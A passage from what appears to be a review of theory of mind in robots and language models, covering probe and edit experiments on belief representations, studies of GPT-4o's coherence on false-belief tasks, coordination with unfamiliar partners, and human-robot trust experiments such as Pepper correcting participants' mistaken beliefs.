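Researchers rarely know everything an animal has experienced, which Heyes gives as one reason why observations in the wild cannot settle the dispute. With a robot, researchers can search the whole training record for episodes that would teach a shortcut. They can also remove those episodes and retrain the robot, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did when they trained ToMnet without swaps.

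Engineers can also make two identical copies of one robot observer, let one wear an opaque visor and the other a see-through visor of the same colour, and then show both the same trial. If the copies are deterministic, any difference in their predictions must come from what happened while they wore the visors. Kano and colleagues had to use two groups of apes, which inevitably differed in other ways.

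The next step is to look for a variable that carries the other agent's belief. In a program like Leonardo's, the designer can point to it. In a trained network, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the belief from the network's internal activity. If x is the list of activation values at some point in the network, a typical probe estimates the probability that the actor believes the cube is at B as

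p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant c. The probe has to work on trials in which the actor is mistaken. When the actor has seen everything, its belief matches the facts, and a probe could score well by reading where the cube really is.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes to find information about different agents' beliefs inside language models, but noted that this did not show whether the models used it. A probe may find a belief in a network that computes its prediction without using that belief. To test this, researchers have to change the network's representation of the belief and see whether the prediction changes.

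One method shifts the activity in the direction that the probe has found:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much the activity normally varies along it, and α sets the strength of the shift. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied such shifts to the parts of multimodal models that responded most to the difference between true and false beliefs, and made the models more sensitive to that difference. This is evidence that the direction affects the models' answers, but weaker evidence that it represents one particular agent's belief, because attending better to the story in general might have the same effect.

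*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that uses explicit belief variables, each between 0 and 1, to predict what people do in emergencies. The researchers kept the observations fixed and flipped the beliefs. Flipping strong beliefs, below 0.2 or above 0.8, changed the predicted actions a great deal, while flipping beliefs near 0.5 had very little effect. They conclude that the model's confident beliefs strongly influence its predictions. But part of the difference may come from the size of the edit, since flipping 0.1 to 1 is a change of 0.9, while flipping 0.45 to 1 is a change of only 0.55.

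The network's structure also determines what an edit can show. The pedestrian model that Doering and colleagues edited uses its belief and desire estimates to predict the destination. They compared it with a second model that had the same two outputs but predicted the destination from other internal summaries. The two models predicted destinations about equally well, but changing the second model's belief output could never change its prediction, because the prediction doesn't depend on that output. Displaying an agent's supposed beliefs is therefore not evidence that a robot uses them.

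In the first model, marking a place as closed in the belief estimate made the model less likely to predict it as the destination. But the prediction also depends on the path so far, which can counteract the edit. If a pedestrian has almost reached a café, the path still points to the café as the destination, even if the belief estimate marks it as closed.

For the belief observer in the cube trials, an edit should have several specific effects. After the object has moved unseen, the observer's own record places the cube at C and the actor's record places it at B. Suppose an engineer changes the actor's record to A:

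1. The observer should now predict that the actor will drive to A.
2. Its own record should still place the cube at C, and it should go there if someone sends it to fetch the cube.
3. If the engineer also changes the actor's goal from reaching the cube to avoiding it, the predicted path should keep away from A.
4. Its prediction for a second actor, which watched the cube go to C, should stay the same.

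A network that had only learned which movements follow which scenes would be unlikely to show all four effects. The third effect is especially informative because the belief must combine with a goal that was not part of the original prediction.

The rule observer also stores a place, the one where the cube last lay in the actor's line of sight, and changing that entry from B to A would change its prediction too. To tell the two entries apart, the engineer has to look at what changes them. If someone tells the actor by radio that the cube is at C, a record of the actor's belief should change, although the actor's line of sight has not. If the actor has a clear view of the cube but drives past it, an observer that treats seeing as a fact beyond line of sight, as Heyes's Al might, has reason to suspect that the actor's camera has failed, whereas the rule observer does not.

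These tests give Whiten's proposal more content than counting links does. If sight, messages and the actor's own behaviour all change the same entry, and that entry guides predictions, offers of help and attempts to mislead, "what the actor believes" describes it better than any single observable cue. A sceptic could still call the entry a very complex behavioural category, but the disagreement would mostly be about terminology, because the entry would do everything that Penn and Povinelli's definition requires of an inner state attributed to another agent.

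### What a full pass would leave open

A robot could pass all of these trials using only Butterfill and Apperly's registration. Kano and colleagues make the same point about their apes and suggest testing false beliefs about identity. For a robot, a suitable case would be the visitor who mistakes one red-and-blue machine for two. If the visitor has watched the red side go into a shed, an observer that tracks only objects and places would wrongly predict that the visitor will look there for the blue robot.

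The four trials also do not separate a goal from an intention in Bratman's sense. The actor never has to choose between keeping to a plan and switching to a better one, so all four observers could ignore its plans. Separating the two would require a trial like the restaurant game, in which a disturbance makes the other option better.

The experimenter also asks for a prediction in every trial. *Theory of mind in robots and intelligent systems* distinguishes this prompted reasoning from spontaneous theory of mind, in which a system considers another agent's mental states without being told to. A robot in a workshop has to notice for itself that the mechanic missed something. Jung objects that such tests make the observer a bystander, whereas people often reach an understanding by responding to one another. A robot that passed might still be bad at clearing up a misunderstanding in conversation.

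The actor is also much simpler than a person, because it wants one cube, never forgets and always acts on its record. Passing the test would show that the observer can represent a belief, but not how often it would be right about a mechanic who is tired or has changed her mind. Other tests check whether an observer's attributions stay coherent across many questions. Failures of this kind are most familiar from language models.

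Povinelli and Vonk wanted to know whether a chimpanzee attributes an experience of seeing to others. The visor trial cannot answer that question for a robot. To pass, the robot needs only a record that its camera produced no usable image while it wore the yellow visor, and it can apply that record to the actor whether or not either machine experiences anything.

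## Language models as a robot's model of other people

The designer of a belief record has to decide in advance what it can contain. A language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how the text continues, can answer questions about topics its designer never listed, such as wrenches, surprise parties or a colleague's bad mood, because people have written about them. Some roboticists therefore have the robot query a language model about what the people nearby want and believe.

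### A question in place of a record

A simple system of this kind works as follows:

1. The robot's software describes the scene and recent events in words. A vision-language model can also take the camera images themselves.
2. The software adds a question, such as "Where does the mechanic think the wrench is?"
3. The model writes an answer, or gives a probability for each possible answer.
4. A planner, or the same model, turns the answer into an action that the robot can perform.

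If the apprentice phones the mechanic to say that he has moved the wrench, a record like Leonardo's will not include the call, but a language model given a transcript of the call can take it into account without new code.

But this kind of system keeps no lasting record of what the mechanic believes. The language model works out each answer afresh from the prompt. If the robot asks where she will look and then asks what she believes, nothing in the program makes the two answers agree. In Bayesian theory of mind, they must agree because the model computes both from the same probabilities. Liu and colleagues describe the choice between prompting a language model and building an explicit model as partly a trade-off between efficiency and ease of interpretation.

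Adding a memory does not necessarily supply the missing entry. *Belief-Aware VLM Model for Human-like Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that stores past scenes as lists of numbers, retrieves the ones most similar to the present scene, and uses them to approximate belief. The most similar scene might be the one in which the apprentice moved the wrench while the mechanic was out. To use that scene correctly, the system still has to work out that the mechanic didn't see the wrench being moved.

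### Fruit in containers and films at a festival

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether a language model's answers fit together in the way that a model of minds would require. They define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and they derive three criteria from this definition:

- **Coherence:** the model combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically when it predicts actions.
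- **Abstractness:** it applies the same principles to situations that differ only on the surface.
- **Consistency:** its predictions from mental states to actions agree with its inferences from actions back to mental states.

The last two criteria do not require the model to think as people do. A model that predicted everyone would choose the food they dislike could meet both if it also inferred dislike from their choices.

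In the first test world, a man stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. He cannot see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. Nine pairs of beliefs, three sets of desires and nine arrangements of the actual fruit give 243 scenarios. The researchers asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, to predict which container he would open, and read off the probabilities it gave to the words "box" and "basket".

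A rational man would take fruit from the nearby box unless he believed that it held only fruit he dislikes and that the basket held some he likes. He would therefore choose the basket in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, or 36 of the 243 scenarios. GPT-4o's answers matched this pattern in 87.24% of scenarios. They matched the simpler rule "always the box" in 74.07%, so the model was doing more than picking the nearer container. Muchovej and colleagues accept that it may have met the first criterion.

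In the second world, a man at a foreign film festival doesn't speak the language well enough to ask what is showing. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can't see both. Each film is action, romance or a mixture, and he has beliefs about which kind each one is. Every fruit scenario has a counterpart here, with the earlier film in place of the box, but GPT-4o's agreement with the rational pattern fell to 60.08%.

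Muchovej and colleagues then correlated GPT-4o's answers in one world with its answers in the other. A model that applied the same principles in both worlds would produce a correlation close to 1.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
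| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

The published percentages also show that GPT-4o's main error was to choose the less convenient option when a person's beliefs gave him no reason to take it. When they did give him a reason, it almost always chose that option. With the fruit, the percentages imply that it sent the man to the basket in 63 scenarios, including 34 of the 36 in which he had good reason to go. With the films, it chose the later screening in 133 scenarios, including all 36 in which that was rational. In the other 97, it treated a wait of an hour and a half as if it hardly mattered.

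The two worlds are also not perfectly equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance has to sit through the romantic half of a mixed film, and so might sensibly wait for a pure action film. This difference applies to only 18 of the 243 scenarios, so it cannot explain most of the 97 disagreements.

### Reasoning forwards and backwards

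*Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses two tests for the third criterion. The stricter test applies Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action predictions, as in inverse planning, to calculate what it should infer from an action. If GPT-4o predicts that only a man who dislikes apples would walk past a box of them, it should infer that a man dislikes apples when it reads that he walked past the box. In the fruit world, these calculated inferences did not correlate positively with GPT-4o's actual ones. In the film world, the correlations were 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for the two together.

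The more forgiving test feeds GPT-4o's inferred mental state back into the prediction task and checks whether it then predicts the original action. Any mental state that leads to the right action counts. Muchovej and colleagues give these success rates:

| Mental state inferred | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.55% | 81.13% |
| Desires | 57.60% | 83.45% |
| Both | 55.56% | 88.89% |

An inference that ignored the action would be right half the time, because each scenario appears once with each of the two actions. The fruit-world scores for desires and for both together are barely above 50%, but the film-world scores are well above it. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated. The film-world scores don't support so strong a conclusion, although a single causal model used for both prediction and inference should have scored close to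 100% in both worlds.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with perfect agreement rather than with people, who might not reach it either. They also tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. Their method requires the probabilities behind each answer, which they could not get from Claude 3.5. The studies of newer models described below use different tests, so they don't show whether a 2026 model would be more consistent.

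### Altered false-belief tasks

A model trained on thousands of versions of Maxi's story may recognise the story and give the usual answer. Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) introduced a way to check for this by changing a detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In one standard task, a woman finds a closed bag of sweets labelled "vegetables" and believes that it contains vegetables. If the bag is transparent, she can see the sweets and would not believe this.

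Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, altered the task in ten ways and produced 1,088 questions. They gave these to six open models from 2023 and 2024, first asking only for an answer, then asking the model to state the character's belief after each sentence. The table shows average accuracy on the unaltered task and five of the alterations.

| Version of the task | Answer alone | Step by step |
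|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Irrelevant details added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| "In" replaced by "on", or similar | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| A known trickster gives information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Belief follows from someone's feelings | 37.6% | 25.5% |

Irrelevant details made little difference when the models answered directly, so length alone did not lower their scores. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so averages far below that suggest the models often gave the answer to the familiar version. Even Llama 3 70B, which got every unaltered question right, scored 42.9% with transparent containers and 20.0% with changed prepositions.

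In the last row of the table, a woman receives a box from her parents with a card saying they are sure she will like it. She once told them that chocolate truffles are the only sweets she enjoys, so she expects truffles, but the box holds licorice. Reasoning step by step made the models worse at such cases. It helped with the trickster case, perhaps because the model has to keep track of who said what in that case.

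Each model answered at most 14 questions in each row, so a single answer could change its score by seven percentage points or more. Nickel and colleagues have no human scores for the altered tasks. Even in one set of ordinary false-belief stories, people got 83% of the questions right, according to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026).

Newer models do much better. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote 14 new questions on Ullman's principles. Claude scored 10 out of 14 when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it did not. GPT-5 scored 9.5. Without reasoning, Claude claimed that a man who had filled a shoebox with toys and labelled it himself would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. They take this as a sign that training models to reason makes them more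 reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

Almost all the remaining failures came from two alterations that require the reader to picture the scene. In one story, a boy leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and someone moves it to a suitcase. The flower is never shut inside anything, so he would presumably see it as soon as he came in. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. Every model scored zero on this alteration, and only GPT-5 scored above zero on the other.

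This weakness matters in a robot because it often needs to know what a person can see. Older robots such as Leonardo worked this out with geometry.

### From belief to action

A robot also has to act on what it infers. Nickel and colleagues cite an experiment by Riemer and colleagues in which language models correctly predicted that an opponent in rock, paper, scissors would keep playing rock, but struggled to adapt their own play to win.

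Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MindPower*, tested the whole route from perception to action with 590 scenes in two household simulators. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on the kitchen table and goes out. David puts it in the refrigerator, and Alice comes back and walks around. From a video, the model has to produce six layers of output:

1. **Perception:** what happened.
2. **Belief:** Alice thinks the apple is on the table, but it is in the refrigerator.
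3. **Desire:** to help her find it.
4. **Intention:** to take the apple out and give it to her.
5. **Decision:** to correct her false belief by doing so.
6. **Action:** walk to the refrigerator, open it, pick up the apple, walk to Alice.

The second layer contains both the robot's beliefs and Alice's, and the model has to distinguish between them. General vision-language models had already had difficulty identifying the robot's own body in the experiment with the G1 humanoid.

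Zhang and colleagues compared the text of each layer with a reference answer. For the last layer, they also measured the share of the reference actions that appeared in the model's plan. All scores are out of 100.

| | Belief | Decision | Actions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.81 | 56.66 | 26.26 |
| Zhang and colleagues' trained model | 46.49 | 47.12 | 15.40 |
| GPT-4o | 39.47 | 34.35 | 2.91 |
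| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.79 | 33.87 | 2.54 |

The last measure is so strict that people scored only 26.26. Someone who told Alice where the apple was would match none of the four actions. GPT-4o could therefore help in more than 3% of cases, but people still matched nine times as many actions. Some smaller models scored zero because they wrote commands such as "identify", which the simulated robot could not carry out. The trained model was trained on 80% of the scenes, so part of its lead may come from learning the expected format.

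Stating the beliefs seems to have helped GPT-4o. Its action score was 2.91 when it wrote out all six layers, 0.90 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 0.82 when it gave its decision without reasoning first. These differences are small in absolute terms and come from about 118 test scenes.

Models could explain their reasoning convincingly and still plan badly. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade reasoning from models and people on its logic, its completeness and whether it took the robot's point of view. GPT-4o gave its own answers 8.05 out of 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.56 and people's 8.19. But when a man in a wheelchair could not reach a cup, GPT-4o inferred that he wanted to open a refrigerator.

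In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) found a similar gap in a game. One virtual character knows which of two boxes holds money and has to guide or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Eleven vision-language models mostly failed at this, and telling them to consider the other character's beliefs made no reliable difference. A system with a separate theory-of-mind module succeeded, though its designers had specified the module's structure by hand. The researchers left out closed models and any with more than 15 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest models.

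### Putting the guesses into an explicit model

An engineer can also combine the two approaches by using a language model for its general knowledge and keeping the robot's belief about the person in a separate record. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robot arm. The robot and a person build one structure out of coloured pieces, but each knows only how it should look from their own side. For each view the person might be trying to build, a language model lists the moves she would probably make. It then rates how well her actual moves fit each view, and the robot uses these ratings for inverse planning instead of a formula based on the cost of each move. If two views are equally likely at first and her move gets ratings of 0.6 and 0.2, the probability of the first rises to 0.6 ÷ 0.8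 = 0.75. The robot carries these probabilities over to the next turn.

This design partly meets Muchovej's third criterion, because the robot infers the goal from the language model's own predictions of what each goal would lead to. It does not help with the second, because the inferred goals will be wrong if the language model predicts people badly in an unfamiliar task. A separate program checks that each move the robot proposes is physically possible. Five graduate students tried the system and needed fewer steps with it than with a version that did not infer their goals. The trial shows that the method runs on a real robot, but it included too few people to measure the method's benefit.

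*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports a related result for written stories. Models scored substantially higher when the researchers translated each story into a formal planning language and used a program to track the events. Ordinary software is good at tracking who was present when something moved.

### Social skill or an uneven model of minds

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is socially skilled without having a causal model of minds. A competing interpretation is that such systems have a model that works better for some mental states and situations than for others.

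Several results favour the second reading. GPT-4o's belief inferences carried over well from fruit to films, which would be surprising if it had learned separate answers for each setting. The newer models solved most of de Haan's altered tasks, and their failures were mostly in scenes they had to picture. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) finds that language models reuse the same internal slot for a belief about the world and for a belief about somebody's belief, which suggests some shared machinery. Scores are also uneven in *OmniToM* (2026), which asks models to set out characters' beliefs explicitly. On one measure, GPT-5 scored between about 73 and 91 out of 100, depending on the type of story.

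The second reading can fit almost any pattern of success and failure, so it is informative only if it predicts where a system will fail. One such prediction is that models will be poor at working out what is in plain view, and this has held for Nickel's older models and de Haan's newer ones. Nobody has a comparable account of why GPT-4o's inferences about desires changed so much between fruit and films.

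Someone who deploys a robot needs to know whether its errors are predictable, but does not need to settle what counts as a real theory of mind. If the language model is uneven in known ways, an engineer can work around its weaknesses, for example by using the camera and a map to calculate what the mechanic can see and stating it in the prompt. If the model is only socially skilled, good results in a workshop are no reason to expect good results in a hospital. It is safer to assume the model is only socially skilled until someone has tested the robot where it will work.

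Based on Muchovej's criteria, the engineer could describe the same situation with a wrench in a toolbox and with a bandage in a drawer, and check that the language model's predictions match. The engineer could then tell the model which drawer the nurse opened, ask what she wanted and believed, and check that the model would predict the same drawer from those answers. A new version of the model would need the same tests because it may have different weaknesses.

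## Whether modelling minds improves cooperation

A robot working beside a mechanic benefits from learning more about her only if that changes what it does. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will need a wrench next and a 40% chance of a drill. Fetching the right tool saves her 30 seconds, and fetching the wrong one saves nothing. A robot that always brings the wrench saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 seconds on average. A robot that always inferred her goal correctly would bring the right tool every time and save 30 seconds, so inferring her goal saves at most 12 more seconds on average.

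More generally, let U(a, s) be the value of action a when the other agent's hidden state is s, and let E be the average over the possible states. The most that knowing s can add is

E[ maxₐ U(a, s) ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, s) ]

The robot chooses its action after learning s in the left-hand term and before learning it in the right-hand term. The difference is zero if one action is best in every state. For example, a robot that can carry both tools on a tray gains nothing from knowing which one the mechanic wants. Inference can also do harm if the robot always acts on its guess. If it guesses right in a share q of cases, it saves 30q seconds on average, so when q is below 0.6 it would do better to ignore her and always bring the wrench.

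### What each step adds to joint work

The steps from position to nested belief each make some new kind of help possible.

| What the robot represents | What it can then do |
|---|---|
| The mechanic's position | Leave her room to work |
| Her motion | Bring a tool to her hand as she reaches out |
| Her goal | Fetch the next part before she asks |
| What she sees | Put the part down where she will notice it |
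| What she believes | Tell her that the wrench has moved |
| What she thinks the robot believes | Explain why it is going to the blue toolbox, if she would take this for a mistake |

Each step down the table also requires more sensing and leaves more room for error. Many joint tasks hardly need the kinds of modelling in the lower rows. For example, two robots carrying a plank have to match their speed and grip, but neither is likely to have a false belief about the plank that the other needs to track.

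### Choosing a strategy for an unfamiliar partner

Inferring a partner's goals and habits should help most when the partner is a stranger. In zero-shot coordination, an agent has to work with a partner it has never practised with. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and plays one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and either passes or guesses the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. Agents that train together settle on a code, such as A for 1 and B for 2. There are 24 codes that give each number its own letter, so a Bob trained with one Alice will probably misread another.

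The usual remedy is to train one agent with many partners. Ni and colleagues argue that such an agent tends to settle on a compromise that works fairly well with everyone and never really adapts. Their system keeps several specialists and switches between them:

1. The researchers train ten pairs of agents. Each agent gets random extra rewards, for example for picking up plates, so the pairs develop different habits.
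2. They exchange partners between pairs. The similarity of two pairs is the total score of the two mixed pairs divided by the total score of the two original pairs. If the original pairs score 200 and 160 and the mixed pairs score 90 each, the similarity is 180 ÷ 360 = 0.5.
3. A program groups similar pairs, and the researchers train one specialist to work with each group.
4. They train one network per group to predict what a partner from that group will do next, and a general network on all the groups.
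5. During play, the system compares each group network's predictions with those of the general network, which has also observed the partner so far. The specialist for the closest group takes control.

The test was Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks make onion soup. Each soup needs three onions, 20 time steps of cooking and a plate, and the cooks have 400 steps to deliver as many soups as they can. In one of the seven kitchens, one cook has to pass every onion to the other across a counter. Another is so cramped that the cooks easily get in each other's way.

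With ten new partners, the system matched or beat the single all-purpose agent in six of the seven kitchens when it could see the whole room, and in all seven when it could see only part of it. Ni and colleagues present the scores in charts and state only an average scaled reward of about 0.7 to 0.8 in the text. That average changed little when they fixed the number of groups between two and five, but it fell when they removed the switching. In the hardest kitchen, enlarging the pool of training partners from 5 to 75 helped the switching system more than it helped the all-purpose agent.

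These results are stronger evidence for adapting to one's partner than for modelling the partner's mind. Ni and colleagues use "intention" to mean the next thing the partner picks up, puts down or delivers, such as an onion dropped into a particular pot. That is closer to a short-term goal than to an intention in Bratman's sense, and the training label is what the partner did next. When the networks instead predicted which of six basic actions the partner would take, such as moving left, performance was almost as good. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising what kind of partner this is, and the partner's habits of movement are nearly enough for that.

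The partners were also trained agents with fixed strategies, so evidence from early in the game remained useful to the end. A person may change her approach after seeing what her partner does. Ni and colleagues note that a shorter memory would make such changes easier to follow, but the experiment included no people.

### Two arms and a cup of coffee beans

*Latent Theory of Mind* (He, Schwager and colleagues, 2025) studies two robot arms that have to pour coffee beans from a cup into a small pot. One program could control both arms, but a brief fault in one arm might then make the whole task fail. The researchers therefore gave each arm its own diffusion policy, a program that learns from demonstrations to turn random noise step by step into a smooth movement. Each arm has a wrist camera and sensors for its own pose, and both receive images from a fixed camera overlooking the workspace.

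Each program compresses its input into two lists of numbers. The private list p summarises the wrist camera and the pose, and the consensus list c summarises the fixed camera's picture. For arms u and v, training reduces the difference between the consensus lists:

L₁ = ‖c_u − c_v‖²

This term alone allows a useless solution, since two lists of zeros agree perfectly. To prevent that, He and colleagues added a term inspired by theory of mind, in which a predictor network ψ has to reproduce the other arm's private list:

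L₂ = ‖p_v − ψ(c_u, p_v)‖²

The same term applies with u and v exchanged. A third term pulls the less confident arm's consensus list towards the more confident arm's.

| Control method | Full successes in 15 trials |
|---|---|
| One program for both arms | 15 |
| Separate programs | 7 |
| Separate programs trained to agree | 9 |
| Latent Theory of Mind | 13 |
| Latent Theory of Mind with messages | 14 |

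Only the rise from 9 to 13 bears on L₂, and it is weak evidence. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in five. The methods also differ in the split into private and consensus lists and the confidence term as well as in L₂, and none of the five versions leaves out only L₂.

The formula for L₂ is also odd because the predictor's input includes p_v, the list it has to reproduce. The predictor could therefore succeed by copying p_v, and L₂ would then not require the consensus list to contain anything useful.

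Even without this flaw, the name would be hard to justify. He and colleagues describe the private list as the other arm's "internal state/intention", but it summarises a camera view and a pose. Predicting this list is the part of the method closest to perspective-taking, yet the list has no separate entry for a goal that might differ from the arm's own, or for a belief that might be false. The predictor also works only during training, because neither arm has the other's private list once they are pouring without messages. The method teaches two programs to summarise a scene in compatible ways, which is useful but does not meet Penn and Povinelli's definition.

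He and colleagues added messages because one arm can misread the other's movement and set off a series of corrections, as with the corridor robots. With messages, each arm mixes a share η of the other's consensus list into its own before it acts. This multiplies the difference between the lists by 1 − 2η, so η = 1/4 halves it. Robots that can exchange data this way have less need to guess what the other will do. The program that controlled both arms didn't need to guess at all, and it never failed.

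### A correction that most people refused

If a robot notices that a person is mistaken, it can correct her belief only by telling her, and only if she accepts what it says. In *Can You Handle The Truth?*, Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust a robot more when it points out their mistakes. Each of 98 participants drew a slip of paper showing an order of three colours, such as green, red, blue. The participant watched the experimenter put a ball of each colour into its own box, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. Meanwhile, the experimenter swapped two of the balls.

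Each participant came back and asked Pepper, the humanoid robot from Hellou's earlier work on false beliefs, for the balls in order. Pepper pointed to boxes and tried to work out the order on the slip. Its program separately recorded where the balls were and where the participant believed they were. Pepper corrected the mistaken belief for 50 people when that belief led to a disagreement, and followed the instructions of the other 48.

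The two groups' ratings did not differ reliably on Pepper's warmth (p = 0.75), its competence (p = 0.28) or either measure of trust (p = 0.44 and 0.75). People who received a correction also did not feel more strongly that Pepper had taken their initial belief into account. With groups of this size, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

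The result probably arose mainly because 42 of the 50 people rejected the correction. Only an accepted correction led Pepper to the right order, so the task ended in the same error for most participants in both groups. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would regard a robot that had successfully corrected them.

The eight participants who accepted the correction rated Pepper's moral trustworthiness higher than the 42 who rejected it did. Hellou and colleagues suggest that a successful correction may increase moral trust. Trust could equally have made people more likely to accept the correction, because participants were not randomly assigned to accept or reject it, and those who accepted it often said they trusted technology in general.

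Some participants were "surprised and suspicious" when Pepper contradicted them, and some trusted the experimenter more. Their doubts were reasonable, because they had seen the balls go into the boxes and had no evidence that Pepper had seen anything different. Pepper represented what they believed about the balls, but not whether they believed that Pepper could know better. Hellou and colleagues propose that the robot should say that it saw the experimenter exchange the balls during the questionnaire, which would give the listener a reason to change her mind.

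An earlier experiment by Romeo and colleagues was more encouraging. Hellou and colleagues report that people in a maze task judged a robot with theory of mind more reliable. But a hidden person controlled part of the robot's behaviour (the Wizard of Oz method), so the result shows how people respond to apparent understanding, not what a robot can do alone.

### Robots that tell stories

Winfield has proposed that robots share their simulations by speaking. A consequence engine already simulates possible actions, such as turning left, to predict their results. In the design that Winfield and Blackmore describe, robot A describes one of these actions and its predicted result aloud instead of carrying it out: "If I turned left, I would collide with the wall." Robot B, which has the same kind of body and engine, converts the speech back into an action and runs it in its own simulator in place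 of one of its own candidate actions. B can then learn about a hazard without going near it.

The word "I" complicates the simulation, because B has to start from A's position and decide whose map to use. If B uses its own map and finds no wall on the left, either A is mistaken or B has failed to detect the wall. If B stored that disagreement, it would have a record of something that A treats as true and B does not, obtained by listening to A without working out what A could see. Winfield and Blackmore's design does not include such a record.

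Winfield and Blackmore suggest giving the robots a long-term memory of stories and of the simulations behind their own actions. A robot that remembers which simulation led it to turn left can give that as its reason. It could also choose which story to pass on by simulating them all and picking the most dangerous, so that warnings spread through the group. Microphones and speech recognition make errors, so stories would change as they passed from robot to robot. Winfield and Blackmore want to study those changes as a model of culture.

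In 2021 the storytelling experiments were still in preparation, with no results reported. Other groups have since built systems that do parts of the task. The robot arms in He's work pass each other summaries of a scene as lists of numbers that would mean nothing to a person. Pepper told people in words that the balls had moved, but it did not describe a simulation. A person could in principle listen to a storytelling robot too, but she would not have the robot's body or its engine for running the story.

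An experimenter could check stories of this kind against the simulations they came from, because Winfield's laboratory logs each robot's internal decisions. That would be an advantage over most explanations that robots give. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers rarely check whether a robot's explanation matches its actual reasoning.

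### Meaning made between people

Jung thinks the whole approach rests on three mistaken assumptions: that meaning travels from a hidden state to outward behaviour, that an observer understands the behaviour by inferring that state, and that the behaviour and its context already contain everything the observer needs. He contrasts them with research on conversation, which treats meaning as something people produce together, move by move. For example, a raised hand becomes a greeting if the other person waves back, but a signal to stop if she stops walking.

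On this view, everything a robot does is partly a test of how the situation should be understood. Jung thinks engineers should put less effort into modelling hidden states and more into making robots respond promptly, notice whether a partner is reacting, and repair misunderstandings. He does not reject theory of mind altogether, but he expects robots that rely on it to reach a plateau, because it covers only some of the situations people find themselves in.

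The Pepper experiment gives this argument some support. Pepper had the right belief on record but still failed with 42 of 50 people. When they refused the correction, it carried on with their mistaken instructions. It might have done better to ask them to open the box.

Jung also points to language models, which give sensible replies by predicting a plausible next step. This example is weaker support, because researchers still disagree about whether these models represent other people's beliefs when they do so.

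### What the merging car assumes about the driver

Jung's other main example is a self-driving car. He cites *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that a car can cope with traffic by modelling "social dynamics rather than internal states", but the system's equations do not support this.

Sadigh and colleagues wanted to improve on cars that predict where other drivers will go and then keep out of their way. Their car takes into account that drivers will react to it. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues gives the two steps of its planning:

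u_R* = argmax R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

u_H*(x, u_R) ≈ argmax R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the present position and motion of the cars, u_R is what the robot car might do and u_H is what the human driver might do. The first line gives the best plan for the robot car, given how the driver will respond. The second gives her predicted response, which is the action that maximises her own reward, R_H.

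R_H is a weighted sum of features, where each weight represents how much the driver cares about that feature. A companion paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), lists features such as staying near the middle of the lane, making progress and keeping away from other cars. The researchers learned the weights from people's driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences much as inverse planning infers goals. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes the model in the same way.

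The system models the driver's preferences, and this changes what the car does. The car merges behind the driver if the program treats her as a moving obstacle, but in front if the program gives her a reward function, because it then predicts that she will brake to avoid a collision. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that planning with the driver model was more efficient than treating her as an obstacle.

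Something of Jung's description survives. The 2016 planner learned its reward function in advance and had no hidden variable to estimate on the road, so it did not work out what this particular driver was like. The companion paper added one, whether she is attentive or distracted. To find out, the car edges towards her lane and observes her response. It chooses its actions by

information gained + λ × progress towards its own goal

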